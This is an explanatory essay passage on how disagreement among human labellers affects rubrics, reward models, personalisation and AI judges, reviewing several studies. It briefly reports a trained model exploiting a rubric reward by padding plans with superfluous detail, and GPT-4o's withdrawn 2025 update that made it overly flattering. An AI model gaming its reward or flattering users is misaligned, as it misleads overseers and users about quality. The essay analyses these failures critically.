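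In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a rubric affects agreement between people and AI graders. They had two AI models use different rubrics to score school essays and AI answers to instructions that people had already scored. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of texts that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

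When GPT-4o scored all the criteria together, its scores for word choice in one set of essays had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.44 with the human scores. The correlation rose to 0.55 when GPT-4o scored each criterion separately and also saw extra context and three example essays. Ignoring ties, it ordered 78% of pairs of essays as people did, up from 72%. The other grader, a Llama model, had a tau of 0.55 for word choice with separate scoring alone, but 0.51 when it also saw the context and examples.

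Splitting a judgement into parts did not always help either. When GPT-4o gave each response to an instruction one overall score, its tau with people's overall scores was 0.54. When people and GPT-4o instead answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response, tau was 0.46 if GPT-4o answered the questions one at a time, but only 0.17 if it answered them all at once, because it answered yes too often.

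GPT-4o's overall essay scores also matched its scores on separate criteria more closely than people's did. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign of a consistent understanding of quality. But GPT-4o may have scored everything from one general impression, like the crowd workers who marked down accurate summaries for bad grammar. The comparison with people is also rough, because the people who gave the overall scores were not the ones who scored the separate criteria.

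Very specific rubrics seem to help most with checkable work. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four instructors and GPT-4o grade handwritten physics answers. A checklist that gave points for particular steps produced more consistent scores than broad ratings of skill. But the graders used each rubric on a different set of ten answers, so the checklist's set may have been easier to grade. GPT-4o and the instructors agreed least on middling answers.

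The main objection to rubrics is that they may raise agreement by leaving out whatever the judges disagree about. If the three psychiatrists had used a checklist that covered only whether a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI system, their scores for "boundaries" would probably have matched, but the data would not have shown that they disagreed about how much the reminder matters.

A developer could check for this by also asking the same judges for overall verdicts. Suppose two judges' rubric scores correlate at 0.9, and each judge's overall verdicts correlate at 0.8 with her own when she grades the same pieces again. If a judge's rubric scores correlate at only 0.4 with her overall verdicts, the rubric leaves out much of what she consistently cares about, or weights it differently than she does.

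### Rubrics as a training reward

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. An AI model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each. During training, a frozen copy of the original model graded each new plan. A requirement counted as met only if that part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of requirements met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

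Machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. That overall score hides a trade-off, because the experts favored the trained model's plans 77% of the time on meeting the goal's requirements, but 44% of the time on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

All three experts agreed on 33 of the goals, favouring the trained model's plan on 31 of them. If each expert had independently picked that model's plan 70% of the time, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%). The experts generally preferred the trained model, but these figures provide no evidence that they agreed on which goals its plan was the worse one for.

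A model can also learn to exploit a rubric. In Goel and colleagues' training run, the training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger AI grader's scores no longer rose as fast. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers used the version from step 100.

They also left judgements of a project's novelty and value to human researchers. This was sensible, but the experiment therefore tested rubrics on the parts of research planning where people agree most easily. It doesn't show that a rubric can determine which projects are worth doing.

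### Expert labels and discussion

Expert labels are useful when people disagree because some lack skill, but they also bring in the experts' own preferences. If a company hires only graduates of one writing programme as labellers, its model may learn that programme's style as if it were quality. Discussion lets judges point out what others missed, but some may give way without being persuaded.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested for this. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The study then checked whether each researcher's preferences agreed better with those of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Giving way to a partner would do little to raise this agreement.

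Agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for preferences that researchers held strongly afterwards. Most of this gain depends on counting only the preferences they were confident about. Across all preferences, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before and no better than chance. Among strongly held preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgements others would share, without making them agree more overall.

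Averaging the partners' original scores gave agreement of only 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than smooth out errors. Baig and colleagues also had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 32%, someone had misread the proposal, did not know of earlier work, or found the text confusing. Discussion can often fix these.
- In 23%, the researchers expected different results, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. Running the experiment would settle many of these.
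- In 21%, they weighted importance, practicality and novelty differently, or combined them differently. These are the likeliest differences of taste.

The rest were about how well a proposal answered its prompt, or had other causes. The percentages are rough because the AI model worked from short summaries it wrote itself. All ten researchers came from one fellowship and one research centre, so agreement between the pairs could reflect shared training.

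AI graders can converge too. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, had three AI models grade students' oral exams, read one another's scores and reasons, and then revise their own scores. In a class of 36, the share of marks on which all three agreed rose from 29% to 74%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models were responding to the reasons, partly because the most lenient model changed its scores the most, but cannot rule out that the models moved toward each other's scores regardless of the reasons.

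The average grades are also consistent with simple compromise. The three models' averages started at 16.3, 13.7 and 13.0 out of 20, with a mean of 14.3, and then moved towards that mean by 1.3, 0.3 and 0.9 points. Each model moved between about half and two-thirds of the way, and the most lenient moved furthest because it started furthest away. Greater agreement through compromise doesn't show that the grades became more accurate.

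### Keeping the split in the labels

If people disagree because their tastes differ, developers can keep the disagreement, for example by predicting a range of scores for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, whereas *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B.

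Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of scoring 9 and a 40% chance of scoring 3, while answer B always scores 6. A wins 60% of the time, and the model represents A as the answer that divides people. But A would also win 60% of the time if it always scored 6 and B had a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 9. Labels that only compare A with B therefore can't show which answer is divisive.

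The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models on standard tests. Those tests check whether a model picks the preferred answer, so they don't show that its predicted range matches the real range of opinion.

Another method groups labellers who tend to agree and trains a model to predict each group's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 datasets of short texts labelled for sentiment, emotion or hatefulness. For hate speech, a version of the model with a separate output for each group averaged 73.9 on a 100-point accuracy scale that counts rare categories as much as common ones, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority votes.

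These gains are less impressive than they look. Only 15 of the datasets had enough labellers to need clustering. In two of the sentiment datasets, Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-vote model scored almost exactly the same as if it had always given the most common label. It had apparently learned nothing there, so almost any working method would have beaten it.

Belay and colleagues also combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against majority labels, so their test shows that clusters can help predict the majority, but not that they serve minorities better. The number of clusters depended mostly on how many labels each text had, and there was no evidence of that many viewpoints.

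In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels by the values behind them, using labellers' written reasons, an expert list of values, or facts about the labellers such as age or ethnicity. They train the model to be calibrated for each group. If it predicts a 70% chance that a group's members will call a text toxic, about 70% of them should. Their model was better calibrated for these groups than earlier methods on several kinds of data, including preference labels.

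Grouping people by their written reasons is risky because people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. In the tests, the model also used the labeller's reasons for the item it was predicting, which a chatbot would not have before the user had read its answer. Grouping people by age or ethnicity can turn an average difference into a stereotype.

### Personal reward models

A personal reward model predicts what one user will prefer. It suits stable personal tastes, such as a preference for short answers, and should help most where people's tastes have little in common. It needs enough information about the user, and current models are poor at asking for it.

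*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 AI models on questions from simulated users with hidden preferences about things like jargon, analogies and reassurance. The models had up to five turns to ask about these preferences but asked only 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, the personalised answer fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic one. Accuracy fell by 3.5% on maths problems but rose by 3.1% on social reasoning. AI models played the users and wrote the scoring rubrics, so real people might judge the answers differently.

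A system that learns what pleases a user may learn to flatter her. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward pooled ratings from many users, but the risk is probably greater when a reward model learns from one person who likes to be told she is right.

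A personal reward model can also learn a user's oversight, such as a habit of skipping the end of an answer, as if it were a taste. One safeguard is to require every answer to pass the same accuracy and safety checks, and to personalise only among those that pass. Li and colleagues similarly define a good personalised answer as one that fits the user as well as possible while still being correct. The safeguard works only if developers can tell a fault from a matter of style, which is often easier for a false date than for excessive praise.

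### Variety among acceptable answers

When several answers are good, developers can also train a model to offer different ones. Without such training, models tend to repeat themselves and each other. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues studied 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

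They also collected 25 human labels for each of 1,250 examples, enough to distinguish examples that divided people from those on which nearly everyone agreed. Reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less well where individual preferences differed, even when the answers were similar in overall quality.

Preference labels may contribute to this sameness. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue that labellers favour familiar-sounding text, so training on their choices makes a model's answers more typical. The researchers asked models for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. This made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, without any new training.

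Jack Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) changed the training itself in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. For each request, they sampled several answers and scored them with a reward model. They then trained the model to prefer the most unusual answer above a quality threshold over the least unusual answer below it. The model's stories became 74.6% more varied, with similar overall quality.

Variety helps most when the user can choose. When users split 60/40 between two answers, picking one at random satisfies fewer of them than always giving the more popular one. Showing both satisfies everyone, though it gives them more to read. Rewarding variety can also reward answers that are merely odd. The quality threshold reduces this risk, but if it comes from a pooled reward model, answers that only a minority likes may never pass it.

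### Scoring an AI judge when people are split

Developers often use an AI model as a judge and report how often it agrees with people. This figure is hard to interpret when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A matches a randomly chosen labeller 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. Across many items, the highest possible score is the average share of people who chose the majority answer.

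Scoring against majority labels raises the highest possible score to 100%, but on a question that splits people 60/40, a perfect score would hide the fact that the judge's answer was wrong for 40% of them. Majorities in small panels are also unreliable. On the same question, most of a panel of three random labellers will choose the less popular answer 35% of the time, and most of a panel of 25 will do so about 15% of the time, so a judge may lose points for picking the answer most people prefer.

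An AI judge can also agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. Suppose people split 95/5 on half the items in a test and 60/40 on the other half. Two random labellers will agree about 71% of the time, but a judge that always gives the majority answer will match a random labeller 77.5% of the time. It would seem better than a human judge just because it never gives the minority answer. This may partly explain why OpenAI's automated grader matched doctors better than the average doctor did on most HealthBench themes.

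A better test is to ask the judge for the probability that a labeller will choose A. One common score is the squared gap between that probability and the labeller's choice, which counts as 1 for A and 0 for B, so lower is better. If 60% of labellers choose A, predicting 60% has an expected score of 0.24, while predicting 100% has an expected score of 0.40. Predicting 50% scores 0.25, only 0.01 worse than the correct prediction, so it takes many labels to tell a good judge from an uninformed one.

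Another option is to keep only items on which people agree. For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels, while the best AI model matched 60%. Such a test is clearer, but it doesn't measure how well a judge does on proposals that divide researchers.

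The same model can also look better or worse depending on how it is graded. Anthropic's Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts on four of the TasteVal problems, but did about as well as chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers preferred. The two tests covered different subjects, so the results don't conflict. But a low score for predicting experts' preferences is weak evidence that a model would choose badly when the outcome can be checked.

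### A procedure for choosing a method

A developer who begins with personalisation may teach the model to treat careless slips as tastes, so it makes sense to measure inconsistency first.

1. **Collect repeat labels.** Labellers judge a sample of pairs again a few days later, without seeing their earlier answers. Researchers have tested this as a measurement, and in one small study people repeated 68% of their choices. That it leads to better-trained models is an inference.
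2. **Score criteria separately, and ask for an overall verdict too.** Tests of separate scoring have given mixed results. Using the gap between the two kinds of score to find out what a rubric leaves out is an inference.
3. **Compare experts from different schools.** They judge independently, without knowing who wrote each text. Experiments have shown that copying and reputation can create agreement, but applying this comparison to AI outputs is an inference from studies of art, music and wine.
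4. **Choose a method that suits the pattern.** Researchers have tested most of the methods in the table separately, on different data. Matching them to patterns of disagreement is an inference.

| What the labels show | Likely cause | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| People contradict their own earlier choices | Inconsistency | Average more labels, or record a tie |
| People change their verdicts when someone points out a checkable error | Missing skill or information | Outcome checks, expert labels or discussion |
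| People agree on each criterion but not overall | Different weights | A rubric with fixed weights if the purpose settles them, otherwise personal weights |
| Experts agree within schools but not between them | A school's taste, or a mistake its members share | Check for errors, then give each group its own scores |
| Individuals differ stably, with no clear groups | Private taste, once errors are ruled out | Personal reward models, or several different answers |

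Developers could test the table by using each method to train models on the same labels, then asking new users to judge the models' answers twice. If the table is right, each method should do best on the requests where the labels showed the pattern the table matches to it.
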